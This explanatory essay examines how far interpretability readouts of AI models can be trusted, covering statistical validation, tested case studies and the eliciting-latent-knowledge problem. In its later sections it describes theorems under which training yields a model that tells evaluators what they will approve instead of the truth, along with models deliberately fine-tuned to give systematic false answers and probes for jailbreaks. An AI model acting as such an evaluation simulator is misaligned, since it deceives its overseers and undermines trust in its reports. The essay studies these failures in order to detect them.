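To show that a readout is 99.9% reliable, one can test it on cases with known answers and count its mistakes. If it errs on 0.1% of cases, the chance that it makes no mistakes in n independent cases is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n reaches 2,995. So 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1% needs about 3,000 labelled cases with no errors.

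Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a shortcut to surgeons. After n operations without a particular complication, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 3/n. The same arithmetic applies to safety tests of AI models. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight widely used sets of test prompts, the largest of which has 2,100. A model that gives harmful answers to one prompt in 1,000 would still have a 12% chance of giving none across all 2,100.

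The trial is also hard to pass. A readout with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the maximum allowed, would have only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 cases without a mistake. If it makes one mistake, the number of cases needed rises to roughly 4,700.

Similar cases count for less than independent ones. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group of similar cases and ρ is the correlation within a group. If the labelled cases come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, a tester needs about 10,000 of them to match 3,000 independent ones. Kaur calls the correction only a first approximation.

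Counting becomes impractical for more demanding thresholds. Three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure would take a single aircraft about 340,000 years. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini look back on their argument that reasoning from backup systems and from good engineering practice, like operational testing, runs into limits as the required reliability goes up.

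Some statisticians would object to the figure of 3,000. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious 95% limits can lead to poor decisions later. A decision depends on the expected error rate, which may be well below the limit. Someone who starts by treating every error rate as equally likely will expect a rate of 1/(n + 2) after n cases without an error, so 998 such cases are enough to reach 0.1%. The Jeffreys prior, another starting point that statisticians regard as neutral, gives about 500. The paper advises using what is known instead of either. A good understanding of how a readout works could count as such knowledge, but someone would have to show that it was right for the cases nobody can check.

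The readout can also be less reliable when most plans are already safe. Suppose 99% of plans are safe and the readout never flags a safe one as harmful. A miss rate (the share of harmful plans that it reports as safe) of about 10% is then enough to reduce the share of harmful plans among those it approves to 0.1%. A tester could establish with 95% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than 10% by trying the readout on 29 harmful plans, if it caught them all.

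But the tester would first have to establish the 99%, which takes about 300 labelled plans with no harmful ones among them. The 29 would also have to be plans people already know are harmful, which may be very different from harmful plans that look safe. And harmful plans may be much more common among those an AI system found by searching for plans people will approve.

All of these methods need labels. Uncheckable questions have none, so a tester cannot count errors on them. Friedl and colleagues make the same point about training, where developers cannot give direct feedback on answers about variables they do not observe.

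More sophisticated statistics don't remove the problem. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a way to limit the chance that a system will fail in a way its testers have never seen, but it still needs a function that determines whether each output contains a failure. In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Tan (2026) would let engineers accept AI-produced work on statistical grounds only if they have trusted reference labels, a stable supply of similar cases and an AI system that doesn't change.

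A tester could collect 3,000 labels from questions that people can check, but Kaur points out that a clean record on one set of cases places no limit on the error rate in another unless something links the two. In the earlier example, the human simulator makes no errors on the 9,900 checkable plans, so the 3/n rule puts its error rate on such plans below about 0.03%. Yet it passes all ten harmful plans that people would miss.

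### The ceiling set by the model's own accuracy

So far, "error" has meant any false claim, whatever caused it. An ELK-strength guarantee would remove only errors in reading the model, so if the model is right 90% of the time, a perfectly faithful readout used alone is also right 90% of the time.

For yes-or-no claims, suppose the model is right with probability a, the readout matches the model with probability r, and the two kinds of error are independent. The readout is then right with probability ar + (1 − a)(1 − r). The last term covers the cases where a misreading cancels a mistake by the model. With a at 90% and r at 95%, the readout is right 86% of the time. Raising r to 100% brings this to 90%, and only a better model can raise it further.

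Odds of 9 to 1 justify acting only if the possible loss is less than nine times the benefit. A person whose possible loss is a thousand times the benefit should not act on this readout alone, even with proof that it reports the model perfectly. If the model were right 99.95% of the time, the person could act as long as the readout misreported the model in no more than about 0.05% of cases. Without labels, nobody could confirm an error rate that low by counting errors, so the person would need something like an ELK-strength guarantee. Such a guarantee can be necessary for a decision but not sufficient, because the model itself may be wrong too often.

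*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures the two links separately for language models' ordinary output. It elicits a model's belief, then compares that belief with the truth to score accuracy and with the model's statements under pressure to score honesty. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. The measurement only works where researchers can establish what a model believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that researchers sometimes have no insight into what a model takes to be true, if anything, and that honesty then has no working definition.

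The 90% is an average, and a model may be much more reliable on some claims than on others. Suppose it is right 99.95% of the time on half of its claims and about 80% of the time on the rest. If the readout also reported the model's confidence in each claim, a person could act on the reliable half and ignore the rest. Tan describes statistical methods like this, where a system answers only when its confidence is high enough and the user controls the error rate among the answers it gives.

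The person would need more for this than honesty as Friedl and colleagues define it, because an honest answer doesn't include the probability the model assigns to it. The person would also have to know that claims the model holds with 99.95% confidence are true 99.95% of the time. Checking that by counting would take about 6,000 labelled cases with no errors.

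## Using an unreliable readout where experiment or proof can decide

An unreliable readout can still serve as a hypothesis generator, a source of claims that people test independently before relying on them. The tests then have to filter out the false claims.

### From a readout to a tested claim

The procedure has six steps.

1. Extract the candidates and keep a list of all of them, including any that someone dropped after a quick look.
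2. Restate each candidate as a claim about the world that does not mention the model.
3. Fix the test in advance: what to measure, on whom or on what, and which result would count as failure.
4. Run the test on data or materials that neither the model nor the people interpreting it have used.
5. Correct the result for the number of candidates.
6. Have another group repeat the test on the survivors, preferably one with no stake in the answer.

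The second step is easy to skip. "This feature is active on short DNA fragments" is a claim about a network, and further work on the network can only show whether that claim is true. A blood test can show whether a separate claim about people is false, such as "People with Alzheimer's disease have more short fragments in their blood than healthy people of the same age." If the claim has several parts, each needs its own test.

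The third and fourth steps stop the same chance pattern from both suggesting a claim and confirming it. An analyst who has seen the results can usually find some way of measuring fragment length that separates patients from healthy people, even in random data.

The fifth step matters because tests let some false claims through. If a team tests 20 false claims at a false-positive rate of 5%, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the false-positive rate by the number of claims tested. For 20 claims, each test would use a rate of 0.25%, which would keep the chance of any false claim passing below 5%.

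That is often stricter than a hypothesis generator needs, since later replication will remove some of the false claims. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false claims among those accepted. It uses each claim's p-value, the chance of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the claim were false. For m candidates and a tolerated share q, the team ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kq/m, and accepts the first k candidates.

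Suppose four of ten candidates have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.021 and 0.035, the other six are all above 0.2, and the team will tolerate 10% false claims. Under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the team accepts four candidates, because the fourth p-value is below its limit of 4 × 0.1/10 = 0.04 and none of the later ones meets its own limit. A Bonferroni correction at the same 10% would accept only the two below 0.01. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds if the tests are independent, and under some forms of dependence, but no formula can correct for candidates the team forgot to count.

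### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

The Alzheimer's study that Goodfire published with the company Prima Mente in January 2026 follows much of this procedure. Prima Mente built Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA sequence and methylation marks. To detect Alzheimer's with it, the company trained a further classifier on more than 30 billion DNA fragments from the blood of 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half of them had been diagnosed with Alzheimer's. The patients and healthy people were well matched for age and sex, so these are unlikely to explain the difference the classifier found.

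According to the readout, fragment length dominated the classifier's decisions. To test this without Pleiades, the team calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the median and the share of fragments below a certain size, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. The readout also helped set the size limits, because the model's internal representation of length changes shape near 147 and 167 base pairs, two lengths biologists already knew from how cells package DNA.

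If all 2,478 candidates had been worthless, about 124 would still have passed a test with a 5% false-positive rate. A Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below about 1 in 50,000, which a real but modest marker is unlikely to reach with only 81 people. The team instead drew 100 random resamples of the 81 people and kept the eleven measures that its selection method picked in at least 90 of the resamples. It then combined them into one small classifier.

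Resampling removes measures that depend on a few unusual people, but not a pattern that appears across all 81 by accident or because of how the study collected its samples. Detecting such a pattern requires new people, so the evidence depends on the 25 people from a second study, OPTIMA. The classifier's AUROC on them was 0.78, as given earlier, with a 95% interval that excludes 0.5. This is some evidence that fragment length carries information about the disease.

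There is less evidence that fragment length beats the markers already in the literature. The team put methylation measures through the same selection method, and the resulting classifier scored 0.55, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.79 that overlaps most of the interval for fragment length. If the two scores had come from separate groups of people, the gap between them would be about 1.4 standard errors, and a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in six. A proper comparison would have to account for both scores coming from the same 25 people.

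The same caution applies to the highest score, 0.84, which came from combining fragment length, methylation, and estimates of which cell types the DNA came from. Its interval runs from 0.66 to 0.97, so 25 people are too few to show that the combination improves on fragment length alone. In its write-up, Goodfire reports six classifiers on this group and doesn't mention a test plan fixed in advance.

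The second group differed from the first in age, in how doctors made the diagnosis and possibly in how laboratories handled the blood. These differences make the test more demanding, but it would not rule out an artefact common to both studies. OPTIMA is also an Oxford study, and if patients in both studies gave blood in a clinic while healthy volunteers gave it elsewhere, a difference in storage or delay could change the fragments in the same direction each time. Other illnesses or medicines more common among the patients could do the same.

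The team also tested its final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where it scored 0.51 (interval 0.41 to 0.62). This counts against the classifier detecting neurodegeneration or poor health in general, but it doesn't rule out an artefact specific to the Alzheimer's samples.

Both companies would gain from a positive result. Goodfire used its own interpretability platform and presents the study as a demonstration of what interpretability can do for science. Prima Mente is developing Pleiades for diagnosis. According to the trade magazine GEN, Prima Mente has deployed the model in a clinical study at 15 UK sites and plans to design its own treatments. The 89% success rate GEN reports for detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's is for Pleiades, not the small classifier. A successful clinical study would support the fragment-length hypothesis only if someone also tested fragment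 length separately.

GEN also writes that Pleiades "demonstrated" that fragmentation patterns can act as a new class of marker. Goodfire describes the result as an early proof of concept, with validation in larger groups under way, and reports no replication by an independent team. For now the marker deserves further testing. Goodfire likewise says the readout is valuable because it helps researchers decide which experiments to run first.

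How much the readout contributed is a separate question. Cancer researchers were already studying fragment length, and someone might have tried it on Alzheimer's without examining the inside of a model. Applying the same selection method to the other markers gives a partial comparison. A stronger comparison would test hypotheses from the readout alongside hypotheses that experts proposed without it, and count how many of each succeed.

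### A class of antibiotics

*Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (2024) comes closer to that comparison. Wong and colleagues trained neural networks to predict from a molecule's structure whether it would stop *Staphylococcus aureus* from growing and whether it would poison human cells. According to the review *Addressing antimicrobial resistance* (2026), the training data covered 39,312 compounds, and the networks then made predictions for 12,076,365 others.

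To find out why the networks scored certain molecules highly, the researchers searched each promising molecule for a part that would still score highly by itself. They called this part the rationale. Molecules that shared a rationale formed a possible structural class. This is a borderline readout, since the search uses the networks' predictions for pieces of molecules, not their activations.

The team then bought and tested 283 compounds. Those that worked against the bacteria were concentrated in the classes the rationales had suggested. One class was active against MRSA, a strain that resists many antibiotics, and reduced the number of bacteria in infected mice. Accepting these results did not require trusting the rationales, because the lab tests measured bacterial growth directly.

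A model can lead to a new antibiotic without any explanation. *Addressing antimicrobial resistance* describes another group that tested 7,500 molecules, trained a network on the results and used its predictions to find abaucin, a compound active against the hospital pathogen *Acinetobacter baumannii*. The rationale gives chemists a reason to expect that related molecules will work too, which they can test by making variants with and without it.

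The experiments did not show whether the compounds would be safe and effective in people. Abduljalil, Ataide and Kwan (2026), in *Antibacterial Drug Discovery*, estimate that around 90% of candidate molecules fail before or during the first phase of human trials. Compounds that have already worked in mice should fail somewhat less often, but they are still far from becoming medicines.

### A theorem about knots

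Mathematics offers a more decisive check. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) looked for a link between geometric and algebraic descriptions of a knot, which mathematicians treat as a closed loop of string. The geometric quantities include the volume of the space around the knot when that space has a particular curved geometry, and the algebraic quantities include a whole number called the signature.

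The researchers trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric quantities. It did much better than chance, which suggested that the two descriptions were connected. Attribution then showed that the predictions depended mainly on three of the quantities, and the mathematicians combined these into a single number that they called the natural slope. Their first conjecture was that, for some constants c₁ and c₂, every hyperbolic knot K (one with the geometry just mentioned) satisfies

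|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂

where σ is the signature and vol the volume. In other words, the signature is roughly half the slope, and the error grows no faster than the volume.

The conjecture held in several large collections of knots, and it was false. The mathematicians managed to construct knots that violated it. They then added another quantity that attribution had ranked highly, the injectivity radius inj(K), which measures how tightly the space closes up on itself, and proved that for some constant c

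|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c vol(K) / inj(K)³

The many examples that agreed with the first conjecture were weak evidence for it because it covered infinitely many knots and the examples came from ordinary collections. The exceptions had a special form that someone had to look for. A researcher would have been wrong to treat the conjecture as established based on those examples, however many there were.

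Once the theorem was proved, it no longer mattered whether attribution had described the network accurately. A sharper theorem may still be possible, since the bound becomes very weak when the injectivity radius is small. Davies and colleagues' second result, in representation theory, proposed a solution to an old conjecture but did not prove it, so it deserved less confidence than the theorem.

The success also depended on expert mathematicians, who chose which quantities to feed the network, turned three influential inputs into a slope, found the counterexamples and wrote the proof. The network produced neither formula, and Davies and colleagues describe their method as a guide to intuition.

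Chess has a weaker check. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero's activations, chose ones that seemed new and teachable, and gave four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four then did better on further positions of the same kind. But the study scored an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice, so the improvement shows that the grandmasters learned to predict AlphaZero's moves. The evidence that those moves are good is AlphaZero's record of winning games. With only four players, it is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts rather than from practice.

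### Machine-checked proofs and unchecked ones

Proof can check claims that a model writes down equally well. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

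These manuscripts are ordinary outputs, not readouts, so nobody had to interpret the model's internals to get them. They still show that trust can depend far more on the check than on the source. If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions even if the model is usually wrong. A mathematician still has to read the formal statement and its definitions, because a correct proof of a slightly different theorem would also pass, but reading them takes much less work than checking the proof by hand.

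Readers should at first trust a manuscript without a formal proof about as much as the model's record in that field warrants. Mathematicians can raise that trust by reviewing the argument or translating it into Lean. Until then, it is reasonable to use the result as a lead, or to prove theorems of the form "if this result holds, then…", but not to build on it as established. Because a single gap can invalidate a long proof, a plausible style is poor evidence that the proof is correct.

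### Accurate orbits and the wrong law of gravitation

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that predicts well must have found the rule behind its data, as the successful cases might suggest. They used planetary orbits, which follow a known rule. They simulated 10 million sequences of positions, each from a different solar system, and trained a transformer (the type of network behind language models) to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

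They then fine-tuned the model to report the size of the gravitational force on a planet, and used symbolic regression to search automatically for a short formula that fit its answers. If the model had learned Newton's law, the search should have found that the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

The team tried this on five samples of simulated solar systems and got five different formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The team then gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities and repeated the search. This time the search found Newton's law in every sample, so the search method had not caused the wrong formulas.

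A physicist who looked at only one sample would have arrived at a precise but entirely false law, which a second sample would have been enough to refute. This failure is a good reason to test on new data, the fourth step of the procedure, but it doesn't justify giving up on readouts where such data exist.

Vafa and colleagues judged the model by how it generalised after fine-tuning and didn't probe its activations, so their result doesn't show what the activations contain. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the released model's internal representations and found that it lacked even a clean map of space. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the model had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. The best linear readout of position from its representations of the bins had an R² of only 0.86.

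Liu and colleagues trained new models on a simpler set of orbits, using continuous coordinates and adding some noise to the inputs. What the models learned depended on how many earlier positions they were given. A model given 100 positions represented the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, while probes for force reached only about 0.9. With just two positions, the pattern reversed, and probes for force reached 0.999. The first model's representation resembles Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, and the second's resembles Newton's explanation of orbits by a force.

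So a transformer can learn the right law, which weakens any general conclusion from the earlier failure. But this result is less encouraging for anyone hoping to discover an unknown law this way. Liu and colleagues chose a window of two positions because they knew Newton's law needs only two, and they acknowledge that probing requires knowing what to look for. The Keplerian model also predicted more accurately, so a scientist who studied the most accurate model would have been studying the one that represents force less well.

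The ellipses are still a real regularity in the orbits of planets, and a readout that reported them would pass any test on new planets of the same kind. But it would fail for a rocket that fires its engine. How far a tested claim extends depends on the range of cases tested, so researchers who want a law should test a proposed law on cases that differ as much as possible from the model's training data.

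### Explaining a model and explaining the world

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, argue from results like these that interpretability studies the model, not the world, and that the main obstacle is often that models never learned the real mechanism. If so, even a perfect tool for reading the models would not reveal that mechanism.

Posner and colleagues present mixed evidence. Sparse autoencoders applied to models of protein sequences have recovered features that match known binding sites and structural motifs. But in models of single cells, the attention patterns (which parts of the input the model combines) reflect which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control others. These models have also failed to beat simpler methods at predicting the effects of altering a gene. They conclude that people should build models around reusable mechanisms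 from the start, because nobody can extract an explanation that training did not put there.

That conclusion may be right for a machine meant to do science by itself, but for a laboratory that tests its hypotheses, the gap between model and world mostly means running more tests for each success. Recovering known binding sites also gives the optimistic side limited support, because it shows only that the tools can find what biologists already knew to look for.

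Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that a mechanism inside a model is first of all a source of hypotheses about the subject the model was trained on, and that establishing any of them takes evidence from outside interpretability, such as new measurements or experiments. They still call for reading the model carefully, because a vague or mistaken account of its mechanism yields vague predictions.

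Hu and colleagues draw much of their advice from neuroscience, where researchers have long faced the same difficulty. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing a certain brain region stops the song at once, but the birds recover it after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disturbs other circuits, so it exaggerates what the region does. Switching off part of an AI model can instead understate what that part does, because later parts sometimes compensate. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what a component is supposed to do and predicting in advance which downstream quantities should change and which should not.

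They also report that sparse autoencoders trained separately can find different individual features, although the features together cover a similar part of the activations. Repeating the extraction with a different random start is therefore a cheap way to drop some unstable candidates before the laboratory pays to test them. A feature that appears in every run may still reflect an artefact in the data, so repeating the extraction saves money but adds no evidence about the world.

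In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) distinguish interpretability from explainability, which physicists often conflate. They use interpretability to refer to a model's structure and how it produces its output, and explainability to refer to how that structure connects to what scientists know of the subject. They hold that a genuine discovery needs a high degree of both.

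By that standard the Alzheimer's marker is incomplete, because nobody has shown why fragment length should change with the disease. A clinic could still use it for diagnosis if it reliably separates patients from healthy people among the kinds of people the clinic sees. But a treatment that targets whatever shortens the fragments depends on a causal claim, which only an experiment that intervenes can test.

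### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

Whether people will test a claim also affects which interpretability tools are worth using. In 2025 sparse autoencoders lost much of their reputation after doing badly in comparisons with simpler methods. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, replied that the comparisons had tested them on the wrong tasks. They argue that sparse autoencoders are powerful for discovering concepts that nobody specified, though less effective at acting on concepts specified beforehand.

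Peng and colleagues review two large sets of negative results for sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues built 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and trained classifiers either on a language model's activations or on the features of a sparse autoencoder. The features added no predictive power, even when the data were scarce, noisy or unbalanced. Wu and colleagues used 500 concepts in a benchmark called AxBench. Several simple methods detected the concepts better than sparse autoencoders did. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better than sparse autoencoders at steering a model, or getting it to bring a chosen concept into its answers.

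A plausible reason for the first result is that a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly, so its features contain less information than the activations themselves. A classifier that has labelled examples of a concept can therefore do better with the activations.

A third set of results comes from Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, they trained probes to detect harmful requests, including requests disguised by jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's refusals). They then tested the probes on jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They expected probes that relied on a few interpretable features to generalize better to these new jailbreaks, because such probes would be less able to pick up accidental patterns.

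Instead, an ordinary linear probe held up better on the new jailbreaks than probes that used several autoencoder features, though both kinds were nearly perfect on the familiar requests. Together with other negative results, this led the team to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The features did help the team notice that the harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant formatting, such as a bracket at the end. The researchers think simpler methods would probably have found this too, given more time.

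Results have been better on discovery tasks. To find out what makes people click on headlines, Movva and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of the text, picked the features that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe each one. According to Peng and colleagues, this produced more statistically significant hypotheses than other methods, and human raters found them more helpful. The same five researchers wrote both papers, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

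Peng and colleagues' explanation for the difference is close to the general case for hypothesis generators. A researcher looking for hypotheses can catch an unreliable feature when testing whether the concept predicts clicks, but if someone uses the same feature to detect or steer, its errors do damage directly.

In a discussion of the negative Google DeepMind results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not have produced better probes, so the experiment is weak evidence about sparse autoencoders in particular. He thought losing to simple methods should often lower people's opinion of interpretability as a whole. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the decision was based on several failed applications and known defects in the features, and that most of the impressive uses so far had been in discovery.

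Marks also doubted that most of the value lies in discovery, and put its share at perhaps 35%. He expected more from cases where no data can isolate the unwanted part of a model's reasoning. One of his examples was distinguishing a model that reports what it thinks is correct from one that reports what people think is correct. These are the direct translator and the human simulator. The gain would be large if interpretability could tell them apart, but any test of whether it had succeeded would lack the same data.

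The steering results are also disputed. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) attributes much of the poor performance on AxBench to how earlier work chose and named the features. When Jørgensen and Hansen used labelled data to match features to concepts, steering performed close to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, but still worse than prompting. Because their method needs labelled examples of the concept, it improves the use of sparse autoencoders on known concepts but does not affect the argument about unknown ones.

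Peng and colleagues retitled their paper *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, dropping the earlier title's advice against acting on known concepts. The narrower claim is easier to defend, since better methods may yet improve performance on known concepts.

The line between known and unknown concepts is only a rough guide to whether to use a feature. Basketball players are a known concept, and anyone can measure how often a feature misidentifies them on a list of names. A feature that nobody was looking for and that seems to represent a hidden goal is a discovery, but if no experiment can show whether the goal is there, nobody will catch the feature's errors. A company could safely use an unreliable feature to suggest new kinds of harmful request for its staff to investigate. If it used the same feature to block requests without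 review, each error would reach a user.

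## Whether accuracy on checkable questions carries over to uncheckable ones

When people cannot test a claim, they can often test the readout that produced it on other questions whose answers they know. Getting thousands of those right does not by itself show that the readout is right on questions nobody can check. We can expect a thermometer that agrees with a reference at 10 and 20 degrees to be right at 15, probably, because we know how thermometers work. A readout could be measuring what people would believe instead of what is true, and the two match on every question people can check.

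A perfect score on questions that people can answer reliably can't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator. Suppose someone thinks a readout is equally likely to be either, and tests it on n such questions. Either kind would get all n right, so the likelihood ratio of a perfect score is 1, and by Bayes' rule the odds stay at 1 to 1 however large n is. The same test is very good at detecting random errors, since a readout that errs on 5% of questions has only a 0.6% chance of getting 100 in a row right.

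Validation removes readouts that make mistakes people can detect. Whether the remaining readouts also answer correctly where people can't check depends on which kind of reporter training tends to produce.

### The problem as a causal diagram

Friedl and colleagues study this question with causal influence diagrams, which represent a situation as variables joined by arrows. Some variables describe the world, some are the agent's decisions, and one is the reward that training maximises. Arrows into a decision show what the agent can see when it decides, and arrows into the reward show what the reward depends on.

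In their weather example, the agent sees a question and three measurements: temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine affects all three, so an arrow runs from sunshine to each. The agent may therefore be able to infer whether the sun shone. But the developers have no measurement of sunshine either, so no arrow can run from sunshine to the reward.

Rewarding true answers would be enough to give a model an incentive to be honest if developers could always recognise those answers. Friedl and colleagues imagine a football referee who relies on linesmen and sometimes gets a call wrong, either because the linesmen make a mistake or because he wrongly believes they have taken bribes. If he earns a reward for every call that an infallible video review confirms, he does best by calling whatever he thinks most likely.

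Without an infallible review, someone fallible has to judge the answers. The diagram must then include E, the best guess of an evaluator who sees part of the situation. The agent earns 1 if its answer matches E and 0 otherwise. In the example of the engineer who judges code, E is the engineer's verdict and Y is whether the code works.

### Mistakes that a model can learn

Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. Let x be everything the agent sees, E the evaluator's verdict, and Y the true answer. The evaluator makes a learnable mistake if the agent's best guess about the verdict (the y that maximises P(E = y | x)) differs from its best guess about the truth (the y that maximises P(Y = y | x)).

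Suppose the engineer always approves code with a certain timing fault. A capable enough model can work out that such code is broken and that the engineer will approve it anyway. It gets the full reward for answering "works" and nothing for answering "broken". Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if it always chooses the policy with the highest expected reward, so a robustly capable agent has to answer "works". Every robustly capable agent is therefore an evaluation simulator, and training cannot find an honest one.

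Random slips don't have this effect. If the engineer misjudges 5% of programs at random, an honest answer earns 0.95 on average and a dishonest one 0.05. Even if the engineer misses a recognisable fault 30% of the time, honesty still earns more, 0.7 compared with 0.3. On yes-or-no questions where the agent can work out the truth, a mistake is learnable in this sense only if the evaluator is usually wrong on some kind of case that the agent can recognise. Developers who want to avoid the theorem should therefore look for kinds of code that reviewers usually get wrong, which can exist even when the overall error rate is low.

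### Perfect feedback during training

Theorem 5.2 concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some in at least one situation outside it. The proof compares two reward functions. U rewards the agent for giving the answer most likely to be true, and Ũ rewards it for matching the evaluator. Since the evaluator is always right in training, the same policies are best under both. In the situation where the evaluator errs, the best answer under Ũ gets no reward under U.

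An agent that maximises Ũ everywhere performs perfectly in training, so a training strategy that selects only for performance there provides no basis for rejecting it. Friedl and colleagues call such a strategy indifferent between robustly capable agents and conclude that it may output the evaluation simulator.

The theorem doesn't give the probability that training will produce a dishonest agent. By definition, a strategy counts as indifferent if, for all the developers know, it might output either agent. Real training favors some of the functions that fit the data over others. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites evidence that neural networks tend to learn simpler functions first, and honest reporting could be simpler than simulating an evaluator. If so, training might nearly always produce honest agents. But developers could guarantee this in advance only if they knew that honesty was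 simpler for their particular network, and the theorem shows that perfect feedback can't replace that knowledge.

An experiment with brackets shows that models with the same perfect training record can behave differently. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted the training data equally well: a valid string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or its brackets are properly nested. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings similar to the training data.

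Li and colleagues then tried strings on which the rules give different answers, such as "))((()", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. Some models accepted nearly all of these strings and others rejected most. A small group judged them by the first bracket alone, although they did not rely on that rule for ordinary strings. The number of layers, the training settings and even the random starting point affected which rule a model followed. Li and colleagues could sort the models into groups because the rules of the task determine the right answer for every string.

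Both theorems also depend on simplifying assumptions. Theorem 5.1 applies to almost all diagrams with one decision and one reward, if the best policy depends on how probable different states of the world are and the agent's answer affects only its reward. An adviser whose answers change what people do would violate the last condition. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and developers describe the world with the same variables, and that the evaluator has a correct model of the world. These assumptions make honesty easier to define or reward, so dropping them would probably not restore the guarantee. The theorems concern training on a model's behaviour and do not address what evidence from its internals could achieve.

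### Models that err on purpose

Researchers began testing transfer from models' internals well before these theorems. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name Bob appeared. In the addition task, a model prompted with Bob's name should accept a sum whose first digit is one too high, such as 31 + 27 = 68. They fine-tuned each of eight models on each of twelve tasks, producing 96 quirky models.

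The main test combined two kinds of transfer. The team trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, in prompts with Alice's name, and tested them on the hardest quarter, in prompts with Bob's. A sum, for example, counted as hard if its smaller number was large. A probe could fit Alice's answers by finding either what the model represents as true or what it was about to say, because the two match in her prompts. Testing on Bob's prompts, where they differ, helps show which one the probe found.

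Mallen and colleagues measured how far each probe closed the gap between a floor and a ceiling:

share of gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor, which averaged an AUROC of 0.53, is the score of a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers in Bob's prompts. The ceiling, which averaged 0.87, is the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 75% of the gap, for an AUROC of about 0.79. It recovered 89% when it didn't have to generalize from easy to hard questions. Recovery also varied widely around the average, from 88% on multiplication to 49% on subtraction and 40% on a set of science questions.

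This is evidence that a model can represent the truth while saying something else, and that a probe can find that truth. It is weaker evidence that the probe is not a human simulator. Alice is right about the hard questions as well as the easy ones, so a probe that predicts "what Alice would say" scores the same as one that tracks the truth. Separating the two would require an Alice who starts making mistakes as the questions get harder.

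Mallen and colleagues also tried an anomaly detector, which only flags when the model's processing looks unusual. They fitted it to Alice's easy examples, and it separated Bob's hard examples from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. Some of that score may reflect the change of name rather than the false answers, because Bob's name did not appear in the examples used to fit the detector.

The experimenters knew the correct answer to every question, including the hard ones. They chose such tasks because they would have had no known answers to measure progress against in fields where experts struggle.

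### Readouts trained without labels

Since the evaluator's labels are one source of the trouble, some researchers have tried to do without them. Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction in the activations that behaves as truth should. For each question, it compares the model's activations when the answer is "yes" (x⁺) and when it is "no" (x⁻). If p is the probability of truth that the probe assigns, training minimises

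[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second if the probe is confident.

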